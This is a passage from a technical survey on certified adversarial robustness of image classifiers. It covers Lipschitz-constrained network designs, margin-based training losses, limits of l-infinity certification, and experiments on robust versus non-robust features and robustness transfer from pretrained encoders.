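A gap on new data is possible only if the class is complex enough, which for Lipschitz functions requires a large L. More and colleagues use this to obtain another lower bound on L of order $n^{1/d}$. When they consider only functions whose worst-case loss on the population is small, the bound takes a different form that depends on ε. In the example, this bound levels off at (0.5 − 0.2)/0.1 = 3 as the amount of data grows.

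More and colleagues interpret this as a change in the order of the Lipschitz constant. However, these functions also fit the training data below the noise level, so the bound by Wu and colleagues still applies to them. Only the larger of the two bounds matters, and the new result does not show that a smaller L would be enough.

The new bound also requires κ to exceed $2C_dn^{-1/d}$, where $C_d$ is a constant from the proof. With labels between −1 and 1, κ is below 1. To meet this condition on CIFAR-10, $C_d$ would have to be below about 0.5, but the covering step alone contributes a factor of about 17, so the theorem doesn't apply to image data of this size. It also doesn't cover the losses that classifiers normally use, which More and colleagues leave to future work.

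## Networks built to have a known Lipschitz constant

Because ordinary networks usually get tiny certificates, Lipschitz networks fix a bound on the Lipschitz constant before training starts.

### Why ordinary networks get tiny certificates

A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of the input space. If it has a single output, its l2 Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope in any region. For example, take the network

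$$f(x)=\sum_{r=1}^{n}\mathrm{ReLU}(a_r\cdot x).$$

In each region, the slope is the length of the sum of the active neurons' vectors $a_r$. The Lipschitz constant is the largest of these slopes. With n neurons and d inputs, the number of regions to search can grow roughly as $n^{d-1}$.

Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing a network's Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, proved that the problem stays NP-hard for the simple network above, even though that network is convex. Approximating the constant is also hard. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed that, under a standard complexity assumption,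 no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a rough estimate in l1 or l-infinity. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers, in l2 as well.

These results are about the hardest networks of each kind. A particular trained network may be easier to analyse, and a designer can choose a network whose Lipschitz constant is easy to bound.

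The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants takes little compute, but as a bound it can be far too large. Suppose the first layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, and the second multiplies x₁ by 0.1 and x₂ by 10, with a ReLU in between. Each layer has a largest singular value of 10, so the product is 100. But the second layer undoes the first layer's scaling, so the network outputs (ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂)), which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. For a margin of 1.41, the true constant gives a certified radius of 1, while the product gives only 0.01.

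ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, build on a tighter method called LipSDP. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and weight matrices W₁ and W₂, it proves the bound L by finding a diagonal matrix T, with no negative entries, for which

$$\begin{pmatrix}L^2I&-W_1^\top T\\-TW_1&2T-W_2^\top W_2\end{pmatrix}$$

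has no negative eigenvalues. In the example, T with diagonal entries 0.01 and 100 proves that L = 1. The entries of T correct for differences in scale between neurons, which can inflate the product bound.

The computation this method needs grows with the cube of the number of neurons. Splitting the problem into separate layers reduces the computation, but ul Abdeen and colleagues show that the best bound for each layer is then its largest singular value, so the bound for the whole network is again the product of these values. They also propose checking the conditions on random low-dimensional subspaces. A condition that holds on a subspace can fail in other directions, so this check does not by itself prove the bound.

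Even an exact Lipschitz constant gives tiny certificates if the network is steep. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image. It fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average rate of about 146. Any valid constant for the network's scores must therefore be at least 103. Better estimation can't lower the true constant, so training has to control it.

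### A penalty towards orthogonality

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. Many designs also make the weight matrices orthogonal, so that every singular value is 1 and each linear layer preserves the length of any change to its input. The product bound is then exact for the linear layers, because none of them stretches one direction more than another.

Parseval networks encourage orthogonality by adding a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix W:

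$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2,$$

where the subscript F marks the Frobenius norm. With suitable step sizes, one gradient step on this penalty changes each singular value s to (3s − s³)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999.

However, the training steps that reduce the classification loss can push singular values above 1. If the largest singular value in each of 32 layers is 1.02, the product bound is 1.88, and a certificate that assumes a constant of 1 could overstate the radius by 88%. A certificate is still valid if it uses the product of the layers' largest singular values, computed after training.

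### Parameterisations that always satisfy the bound

A parameterisation converts a matrix θ, which training can change freely, into a layer that satisfies the constraint. The table gives six examples from Brau and colleagues' tutorial. In the table, A = θ − θᵀ is skew-symmetric (its transpose is −A), and D is the diagonal matrix whose i-th diagonal entry is the sum of absolute values in row i of θᵀθ.

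| Method | Weight matrix or layer | Effect on lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | $\theta/\lVert\theta\rVert$ | preserves the most stretched direction, may shrink others |
| Exponential | $\exp(A)=I+A+\tfrac12A^2+\dots$ | preserves all |
| Cayley | $(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$ | preserves all |
| BRO (block reflector) | $I-2\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1}\theta^\top$ | preserves all |
| AOL (almost orthogonal) | $\theta D^{-1/2}$ | never stretches |
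| SLL (residual layer) | $x-2\theta D^{-1}\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta^\top x+b)$ | never stretches |

Spectral normalisation is the simplest method, but it can lose a lot of signal. If a weight matrix θ has singular values 3 and 0.5, the normalised matrix has singular values 1 and about 0.17. Ten such layers with their directions aligned would shrink a change in the weaker direction by a factor of about 60 million.

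The exponential and Cayley maps produce rotations. In two dimensions, A has one free parameter, a. The exponential rotates by a radians and the Cayley map by 2 arctan(a), so a = 1 gives rotations of 57 and 90 degrees. BRO produces a reflection by reversing the part of the input that lies in the span of θ's columns. θ must have fewer columns than rows, because a square invertible θ would give −I whatever its values.

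AOL avoids matrix inverses and long series by rescaling θ to $\theta D^{-1/2}$, where D is diagonal. Each diagonal entry of D − θᵀθ equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, so D − θᵀθ has no negative eigenvalues and no singular value of $\theta D^{-1/2}$ exceeds 1. For example, if θ has columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), the rescaled matrix has singular values 1 and 0.41. If the columns of θ are at right angles, AOL gives an exactly orthogonal matrix.

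SLL is easiest to understand with a single neuron, where θ is one vector w and D is ‖w‖². The layer returns x unchanged when the neuron is inactive and reflects x in the plane w·x + b = 0 when it is active. The layer therefore folds space along that plane. Folding can bring two points closer together but can't move them further apart.

### Convolutions and attention

Image networks usually contain convolutions, which apply the same small array of weights, the kernel, at every position. On a 32 × 32 grid with 64 channels (numbers per position), the resulting linear map is a matrix with 65,536 rows and columns. Constraining the kernel to have Euclidean norm 1 does not guarantee that this map has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (0.6, 0.8) has Euclidean norm 1, but it multiplies a constant signal by 1.4.

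If the image wraps around at its edges, a Fourier transform splits the convolution into a separate small matrix for each spatial frequency. The convolution's Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value among these matrices. The Cayley and BRO methods make each matrix orthogonal, which requires a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer. The exponential method can use ordinary convolutions instead, but it has to compute several terms of the series for every input, even after training.

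Features such as strides (skipping positions) require extra care. In *Orthogonium*, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) present a software library that supports these features, and their tests found critical errors in existing implementations.

Standard attention, the main operation in transformers, has no finite global Lipschitz constant. It replaces each token (the vector for one word or image patch) with a weighted average of all tokens, and the weights depend on products of tokens. Suppose the tokens are the single numbers 0, s and −s, and all the learned weight matrices equal 1. The output for the first token is 0. If that token changes slightly, its output changes by about (1 + 2s²)/3 times as much. This factor is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, and it grows without limit as s increases.

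Limiting the inputs to a bounded region makes the Lipschitz constant of dot-product attention finite, but it can still be large. Other versions of attention replace the dot products with distances or cosine similarities. Brau and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no transformer has been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### LipNeXt and optimisation on the orthogonal manifold

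A parameterisation has to convert θ into an orthogonal matrix, and compute gradients through the conversion, at every training step. The alternative is to start with an orthogonal matrix and use only updates that keep it orthogonal. Orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, so an ordinary gradient step would leave it.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used this approach to train networks with up to two billion parameters. Let X be an orthogonal weight matrix, G the gradient of the loss with respect to X, and η the learning rate. Apart from a constant factor in η, the basic update is

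$$X\leftarrow X\exp(-\eta S),\qquad S=\tfrac12\left(X^\top G-G^\top X\right).$$

Since S is skew-symmetric, the exponential is a rotation, and multiplying an orthogonal matrix by a rotation gives another orthogonal matrix. LipNeXt combines this update with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each entry of the gradient. The printed Adam algorithm leaves out the multiplication by Xᵀ, so its exponent is generally not skew-symmetric. An implementation should apply Adam to S.

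Computing a full matrix exponential at every step would be slow, so Hu and colleagues use only the first few terms of the series, which is possible because the updates are small. If the exponent's Frobenius norm is below 0.05, they stop at the squared term. This truncation can stretch lengths by at most about 0.2 parts per million per update. To stop these errors accumulating, they replace X with the nearest orthogonal matrix after every pass through the training data. They also return to an earlier X at regular intervals and apply half of the total update since then, which stabilises training.

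#### Shifts instead of convolutions

This update works on square matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. Each block applies

$$Z=\sigma\big(MR^\top\mathcal S(R(X+p))+b\big).$$

Here X holds the features at every image position, p is a learned number for each position, and R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels. The operation 𝒮 moves some channels one position up, down, left or right, wrapping around at the edges. It only rearranges numbers, so it preserves lengths. In the default design, one sixteenth of the channels move in each direction and the rest stay in place. Without shifts, information can't pass between positions within the blocks. Removing them reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

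Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a convolution on a single channel preserves all lengths only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift with a possible change of sign. The theorem needs a limit on the kernel's size, because on a circle of four positions the kernel (½, ½, ½, −½) also preserves all lengths. It holds for kernels no more than half as wide as the image, which includes ordinary ones. It doesn't apply to convolutions that mix channels, such as those in the Cayley and BRO layers.

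LipNeXt's activation σ is β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels (0.75 by default) and leaves the others unchanged. The final pooling step replaces each channel with its l2 norm across all positions. Neither operation can increase distances.

### Activations that preserve gradient length

ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it can make a network much flatter than its Lipschitz bound. During backpropagation, each ReLU layer sets the gradient entries for inactive neurons to zero. If this removes half of the gradient's squared length in each of ten layers, the final gradient is 3% as long as it could be. The certificate uses a slope of 1, so it would underestimate the distance to the boundary by a factor of about 32 if the slope stayed that low all the way to the boundary.

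The absolute value function is a simple example of the problem. A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The matrices before and after the ReLU both have norm √2, so the product bound is 2, although the Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1. If both matrices are rescaled to norm 1, the network then computes |x|/2.

MinMax (also called MaxMin) takes neurons in pairs and outputs the larger value followed by the smaller. GroupSort sorts larger groups in descending order. For any input, sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the gradient's length. To compute |x|, a MinMax network forms x/√2 and −x/√2, sorts them, subtracts the smaller from the larger, and divides by √2. Both of its weight matrices have norm 1.

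β-Abs with β = 0.5 can do everything that MinMax does. An orthogonal matrix turns a pair (a, b) into (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the first number and reversing the rotation gives exactly max(a, b) and min(a, b).

Residual layers, which add a correction to their input, make ReLU usable again. In one dimension, x − 2ReLU(x) equals −|x|. In two dimensions, an SLL layer with w = (1, −1) and b = 0 folds the plane along the line x₁ = x₂ and puts the smaller coordinate first.

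*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) proves that residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. In one version, a width of d + 3 is enough for d inputs. GroupSort networks have a similar guarantee, but its proof constrains the weights in the l-infinity norm, so it does not automatically apply to the orthogonal matrices used for l2 certificates. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for networks with several outputs, which most classifiers have.

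### Training for large margins

When the Lipschitz constant is fixed, a larger certified radius requires a larger margin, but the distance between images from different classes limits the margins. If two such images are a distance of 1 apart, their certified radii can't add up to more than 1. The loss function determines how training trades off one image's radius against another's.

A hinge loss penalises any margin M below a target of √2Lε, the value needed for a certificate at budget ε:

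$$\max\big(0,\ \sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon-M(x,y)\big).$$

With L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the target is 0.20. An image with a margin of 0.3 has zero loss, while one with a margin of 0.1 has a loss of 0.10.

Cross-entropy can have a similar effect. One version subtracts an offset m from the correct class's score and divides all the scores by a temperature t:

$$t\cdot\mathrm{CE}\left(\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{F(x)-m\,e_y}{t}\right),\,y\right).$$

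Here F(x) is the vector of scores and $e_y$ is the vector with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. A typical offset is m = √2Lε. With two classes, the loss pushes each margin M upwards with a force of $1/(1+e^{(M-m)/t})$. The table shows this force for m = 0.

| Margin | Force at t = 1 | Force at t = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.018 |
| 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.000000002 |

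At t = 1, the loss still gives considerable weight to increasing margins that are already large, while at t = 0.05 it concentrates on mistakes. As t approaches zero, it approaches the hinge loss.

When t is very large, the loss mainly rewards the average margin. Béthune and colleagues prove that, for some pairs of classes that don't overlap, every 1-Lipschitz function with the largest average margin has an error rate close to 50%. They argue that the default, t = 1, is partly why 1-Lipschitz networks have a reputation for low accuracy.

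GloRo (globally robust networks) adds an extra class, meaning "not certified", whose score is the second-highest ordinary score plus √2Lε. Suppose the three ordinary scores are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and L = 1. At ε = 36/255, the extra class scores 0.40, which is below 0.5, so the prediction is certified. At ε = 72/255, it scores 0.60, so the prediction is not certified. Training with ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged set of classes then rewards predictions that are both correct and certified.

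The EMMA loss adapts the offset to each image, so that training favours a large radius against the class that is close rather than equally against every class. LipNeXt uses this loss. Logit annealing, introduced together with BRO layers, puts less weight on images whose margins already exceed the target, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the others.

### What Lipschitz networks can and cannot represent

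A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not restrict the shape of a decision boundary. For almost any two-class boundary, the signed distance to it (positive on one side, negative on the other) has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and gives exact certificates. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to approximate this distance for an almost fractal boundary shaped like a Koch snowflake.

Leino (2023) proves a more general version in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*. For any decision boundary that a Lipschitz function can produce, some Lipschitz function has the same boundary and certifies every input that is robust at ε. So if inputs from different classes are at least 2ε apart, some Lipschitz function correctly classifies and certifies all of them. Leino cites earlier work showing that the classes in standard image datasets are separated by far more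 than the usual budgets require. The Lipschitz constraint therefore does not make low certified accuracy on these datasets unavoidable. However, the theorem does not show that training will find such a function, or that a function that certifies the training images will also certify new ones.

#### Corners in the decision boundary

ReLU and MinMax networks with ordinary linear layers are piecewise linear. Leino shows that this prevents perfect certification near corners of the decision boundary. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of max(x₁, x₂). This function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the certified radius at (0.8, 0.8) is 0.8. But the nearest point on the boundary is the corner at (0, 0), which is 1.13 away.

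The gap between the certified radius and the true distance to the boundary grows with dimension. With 100 inputs, all equal to 0.1, the maximum certifies a radius of 0.1, while the true distance is 1.

A larger network can approximate the curved level lines needed for exact certificates. In Leino's two-dimensional example, a MinMax network with two hidden neurons could represent a robust boundary, but certifying nearly all the points took 200. Training also encourages rounded corners only near training images, so a new image near another corner may be robust but have no certificate.

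Leino suggests smooth activation functions as a remedy. LipNeXt's final pooling step is already curved because it computes l2 norms, so the theorem about piecewise-linear networks does not directly apply to LipNeXt, though its certificates may still be loose.

#### The harder case of l-infinity

Architecture matters much more for l-infinity budgets. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2022) studies networks that alternate linear layers with an activation applied to each neuron separately. To guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1 in l-infinity, it requires the absolute weights entering each neuron to add up to at most 1.

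These networks have trouble even with a logical OR. Each input consists of d zeros and ones, and its class is 0 if all are zero and 1 otherwise. Any two different inputs are a distance of 1 apart in l-infinity, so a certified radius of ½ is possible. If one entry of the all-zero input is changed to 1, a neuron in the first layer changes by at most 1/d on average over the d choices of entry, because its absolute weights add up to at most 1. Each later neuron combines these changes with weights whose absolute values also add up to at most 1, so its average change is also at most 1/d.

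The gap between two scores can therefore change by at most 2/d on average. For the network to answer correctly on both sides, the gap must change by the sum of the two classes' margins, so at least one margin is at most 1/d. The certified radius in l-infinity is half the margin, or at most 1/(2d). MNIST has 784 inputs, so this limit is about 0.0006, while a common l-infinity budget for MNIST is 0.3. Zhang and colleagues prove that every non-constant function of zeros and ones whose value doesn't depend on their order has a dataset with the same limit.

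No elementwise activation, not even the absolute value, can fix this. β-Abs works in l2 because a rotation by 45 degrees can turn it into MinMax. In l-infinity, the absolute values of the weights in each row of that rotation sum to √2, which exceeds the limit of 1.

A maximum over all the inputs solves the OR problem immediately, since it has a constant of 1 and changes from 0 to 1. MinMax can build this maximum from pairs, but it needs enough layers. Zhang and colleagues prove that an M-layer MinMax network has an error of at least

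$$\frac12-\frac{2^{M-2}}{d}$$

at some input when it approximates the maximum of d numbers between 0 and 1. For four layers and 784 inputs, the error is at least 0.495, hardly better than always answering ½. Representing every function of d zeros and ones takes a depth that grows in proportion to d.

Each neuron in an l-infinity-distance network computes the l-infinity distance between its input and a learned vector w, plus a constant b. If every entry of w is −c and b = −c, with c large enough, the neuron's output equals the largest entry of its input. Two layers of these neurons can represent any function of zeros and ones.

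Zhang and colleagues propose SortNet, which generalises both designs. Each neuron adds its own constants to the inputs, applies an activation, sorts the results and takes a weighted sum, with absolute weights adding up to at most 1. To avoid sorting during training, they set the weights to (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on, for a fixed ρ between 0 and 1. If the values are non-negative, the weighted sum equals the average maximum after setting each value to zero with probability ρ. Training can therefore use one random draw instead of a full sort.

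In the experiments on larger datasets, SortNet is the feature map and a small ordinary network is the head. Each feature can move by at most ε, so it stays within a known interval. Interval bound propagation carries these intervals through the head and gives a lower and upper bound on each class score. The prediction is certified if the top class's lower bound is above the upper bound of every other class.

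This makes the feature-level guarantee useful without a Lipschitz constraint on the head, but computing a separate interval for each score can miss robustness that exists. For example, suppose a feature a lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the two scores are a + 0.1 and a. The first score is always higher, but the two scores' intervals overlap, so comparing them gives no certificate.

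## Controlled training experiments: changing the features and measuring robustness

Fixing a network's Lipschitz constant limits how far its features can move, but training still determines which features the network uses. Several groups have tested how much this matters by changing the features available during training, or the way training treats them, and comparing the results under attack. They keep other conditions as similar as they can. Most of the scores are empirical robust accuracies, which can show what makes a network more or less robust but don't certify that a network is robust.

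### Training images rebuilt from robust features

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether standard training, with no attacks, would produce a robust network if only robust features were useful in the training images. Nobody can edit a photograph's features directly, so they used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to isolate the robust features. For each CIFAR-10 training image x, they picked another training image at random and altered its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until its features in the robust network's last hidden layer nearly matched those of x. They then gave the altered image the label of x.

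Features that the robust network ignores should keep the values they had in the random starting image, which are unrelated to the new label. This is an assumption, because the gradient steps might change those features too.

They then trained a new network on the altered images in the standard way and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network as the filter. The results, in per cent, were:

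| Training images | Training method | No attack | l2 budget 0.25 | l2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.00 |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Rebuilt from a standard network's features | Standard | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Rebuilt from a robust network's features | Standard | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |

The last two rows come from the same procedure and differ by only about two points without an attack. The 47-point difference at a budget of 0.25 is therefore good evidence that the choice of features matters. The results were similar when the new network had a different architecture from the filter, so the altered images don't simply encode the filter's weights.

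The attacks were fairly thorough. In a version that started from random noise instead of photographs, accuracy at a budget of 0.25 levelled off at 48.27% when Ilyas and colleagues increased the number of PGD steps to 2,500 and also tried 1,000 steps with the Carlini–Wagner loss.

They also measured how well the robustness generalised. At a budget of 0.25, accuracy under attack was 77.33% on the rebuilt training images, 62.49% on unseen images rebuilt in the same way, and 48.27% on the original test images. The first drop, of 14.8 points, estimates the robust generalisation gap. The second, of 14.2 points, comes from the difference between rebuilt and real photographs. So a network trained on images filtered for robust features can still lose much of its robustness on new images filtered the same way.

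### Labels that only non-robust features predict

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which almost every label looks wrong to a person, such as a picture of a dog labelled "cat". They perturbed each image by at most 0.5 in l2 so that a standard network assigned it to a target class t, then labelled the image t. In one version t was random, and in the other it was always the class after the image's original class in the list.

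Networks trained on these images still did well on the original test set with its correct labels. On CIFAR-10, they reached 63.3% accuracy with random targets and 43.7% with next-class targets, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data. On a version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals, the figures were 87.9%, 64.4% and 96.6%, in the same order.

In the random version, a perturbation can also push the robust features slightly towards t, and a network could learn from that small shift. Goh found that this can account for a small amount of test accuracy. Next-class targets avoid the problem because the robust features then predict the wrong class. If the next class after "cat" is "deer", every cat in the training set is labelled "deer", so a network that learned from the visible animal would also call cats in the test set "deer".

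The network trained on next-class targets gave the correct class for 43.7% of test images and the next class for 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues instead used an adversarially trained network to create the perturbations, 5.8% of test images were classified correctly and 65.5% were assigned to the next class. Small perturbations hardly change a robust network's predictions, so the visible animal was the strongest signal left in those training images.

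Non-robust features therefore carry real information about unseen images, and standard training does not discourage a network from using them. Adversarial examples can also arise without them. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit such features and cannot be used to train a good classifier.

### The same test on medical images

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, by Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, applies the random-target experiment to five sets of medical images from the MedMNIST collection. The images include tissue slides, chest X-rays, CT slices and ultrasound scans, all reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. The perturbations have an l-infinity budget of 4/255. The scores are balanced accuracies, which count each class equally however many images it has.

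Networks trained only on the relabelled images did much better than chance on all five test sets. They reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides (PathMNIST), where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), where guessing gives 50%. An adversarially trained network reached 83.68% on the same X-rays, so on this task the non-robust features were nearly as useful as the robust ones. Since the targets were random, a small leak from robust features may have contributed to these scores.

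For the opposite comparison, Mouton and colleagues discouraged non-robust features with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when an image and its perturbed version get different class probabilities. They tested the networks on unaltered images, images with artificial corruptions such as blur and noise, and under AutoAttack at 4/255. The table gives the balanced accuracies, in per cent, for tissue slides and retinal scans (OctMNIST).

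| Dataset | Training | Unaltered | Corrupted | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Standard | 88.55 | 24.89 | 0 |
| PathMNIST | TRADES | 76.08 | 45.78 | 57.45 |
| OctMNIST | Standard | 82.90 | 27.72 | 0 |
| OctMNIST | TRADES | 72.60 | 60.90 | 59.00 |

Across the five datasets, discouraging non-robust features lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 points. It improved accuracy on corrupted images for every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. When Mouton and colleagues doubled the budget to 8/255, the trends on unaltered images stayed the same.

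The benefit on corrupted images is harder to interpret than the result with relabelled images. TRADES changes the whole training process, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the features. Mouton and colleagues also note that they did not train any network to cope with the corruptions, which might have narrowed the difference, and did not test images from an independent source, such as another hospital.

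### What a frozen feature map passes on

The experiments so far changed the data and let training find new features. In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) instead froze a pretrained feature map and trained only a linear head for each new task. They could then compare the features' robustness with the finished classifier's.

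They prove a lemma that links the two. Let the rows of the head's matrix W be the class weight vectors $w_k$, and let s(x, ε) be the feature sensitivity at x. For the cross-entropy loss ℓ and any n labelled images,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x_i+\delta,y_i)-\ell(x_i,y_i)\Big]\;\le\;2\max_k\|w_k\|\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s(x_i,\varepsilon).$$

The left side is the average increase in loss under the worst attack. They call the average on the right the adversarial sensitivity score.

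If an attack moves an image's features by s, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change in each class's score to s times the length of that class's weight vector. Cross-entropy changes by at most twice the largest change in any score, and averaging over the images proves the lemma. For other losses, the loss's Lipschitz constant replaces the 2, and the norm in which that constant holds determines how to measure W.

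The factor $2\max_k\|w_k\|$ can be replaced by the greatest distance between two weight vectors, which can be smaller. This is because cross-entropy depends only on the gaps between the correct class's score and the others, and it changes by at most the largest change in any gap. With orthonormal weights, the factor falls from 2 to about 1.41.

A further theorem extends the lemma to the population by adding a term for sampling error. If the loss never exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − ρ, the average increase in loss on new data is at most the lemma's right-hand side plus $M\sqrt{\ln(2/\rho)/(2n)}$. For 10,000 images and ρ = 0.05, the extra term is 0.014M. The sample must be held-out data, as with a certified test set. A bound on feature sensitivity therefore limits how much the average loss increases on unseen data, but the average loss can stay moderate even if many predictions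 change.

#### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet encoders

Nern and colleagues took one encoder adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 and another adversarially trained on ImageNet. They trained linear heads on these encoders for CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) and Intel Image (outdoor scenes in six classes). They used 20-step PGD attacks with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder.

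The last column of the table gives the share of images whose features moved less than the distance from φ(x) to the head's nearest decision boundary, which is the condition for a stable prediction.

| Encoder | New task | Sensitivity score | Increase in loss | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Condition met (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 70.9 | 42.2 | 13.4 |
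| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 0.80 | 84 | 56.2 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 0.47 | 78.5 | 56.8 | 26.3 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 4.14 | 92 | 16 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 9.4 | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 0.14 | 91.2 | 85.3 | 56.2 |

The CIFAR-100 encoder had a sensitivity score of 1.0 on its own pretraining images. The score hardly changed on CIFAR-10 and Intel Image and about doubled on Fashion-MNIST, and all three heads kept a good part of their accuracy under attack. The ImageNet encoder had a score of 1.27 on ImageNet, but its score was 12 times as high on CIFAR-10 and 42 times as high on Fashion-MNIST. The heads for those two tasks lost most or all of their accuracy under attack. The encoder had not changed, so its robustness on ImageNet did not guarantee stable features on other kinds of images.

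These comparisons are valid only within one encoder, because the two encoders scale their features differently and were attacked with different budgets. Even within one encoder, the score does not reliably rank the tasks by robustness, which also depends on the margins. The CIFAR-100 encoder's features moved twice as far on Fashion-MNIST as on CIFAR-10, yet the Fashion-MNIST head kept more accuracy under attack.

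The lemma's bound is loose. For the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, the longest weight vector had length 4.4, so the upper bound on the loss increase was 2 × 4.4 × 0.98 = 8.6, while the measured increase was 0.74.

The table doesn't contain certificates either, because the sensitivity scores come from PGD and so are lower bounds on the quantity in the lemma. Every image that met the stability condition also survived the attack on the classifier, but both tests used PGD, so an image can appear to meet the condition without being robust. A proven upper bound on the movement, such as one from a Lipschitz network, would turn the last column into certificates.

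#### Changing one part at a time

Nern and colleagues had enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 256 pixels wide for the ImageNet encoder. When they enlarged them to only 128 pixels, accuracy under attack rose from 16% to 57%, while the sensitivity score fell only from 15.7 to 12.7. Accuracy without an attack fell from 92% to 86%. Part of the gain under attack may come from the attack itself. Halving an image's width leaves a quarter as many pixels, which halves the maximum l2 length of an attack limited to 1/255 per pixel.

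They also trained heads on increasingly blurred versions of CIFAR-100, using the encoder trained on the sharp images. Between no blur and the strongest blur, the sensitivity score rose from 0.84 to 1.20 and accuracy under attack fell from 46.8% to 35.5%, while accuracy without an attack fell by only 3.4 points. Because the encoder, classes and attack stayed the same, this experiment gives cleaner evidence that a shift in the images can make features less stable.

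In another test, the features stayed fixed and a penalty shrank the head's weights. For the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, the longest weight vector fell from 4.4 to 2.1, and the increase in loss under attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46. That agrees with the lemma but doesn't show that the classifier became more robust, since rescaling the scores can also make the increase in loss smaller.

Fine-tuning, which trains the encoder along with the head, had opposite effects on robustness for the two encoders. With the CIFAR-100 encoder, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.9% to 94.2% without an attack but lowered it from 42.2% to 3.9% under attack. The sensitivity score rose from 0.98 to 8.93. With the ImageNet encoder on Fashion-MNIST, training the head first and then the whole network raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 73.9%, and the score fell from 53.2 to 5.1. A sensitivity score measured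 before fine-tuning predicts little about the finished classifier because fine-tuning replaces the features that were scored.

### Penalties on the relationships between features

In *Inter-feature Relationship Certifies Robust Generalization of Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2024) keep adversarial training but add a penalty on changes in how the features of different images relate to each other. They search for perturbations that raise the loss while preserving the relationships found in unperturbed data. During training, they penalise the correlation distance between the features of an image and those of its perturbed version, to keep their patterns similar.

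The word "certifies" in the title refers to a theorem about the robust generalisation gap, measured in loss. Let $G_{adv}$ be the difference between the loss on new adversarial examples and the loss on those in the training set, and let $G_{std}$ be the same difference for unperturbed images. The theorem builds on Xu and Mannor's algorithmic robustness, with its K cells and limited variation in loss within each. It also assumes independent training images and a Lipschitz loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, it states that

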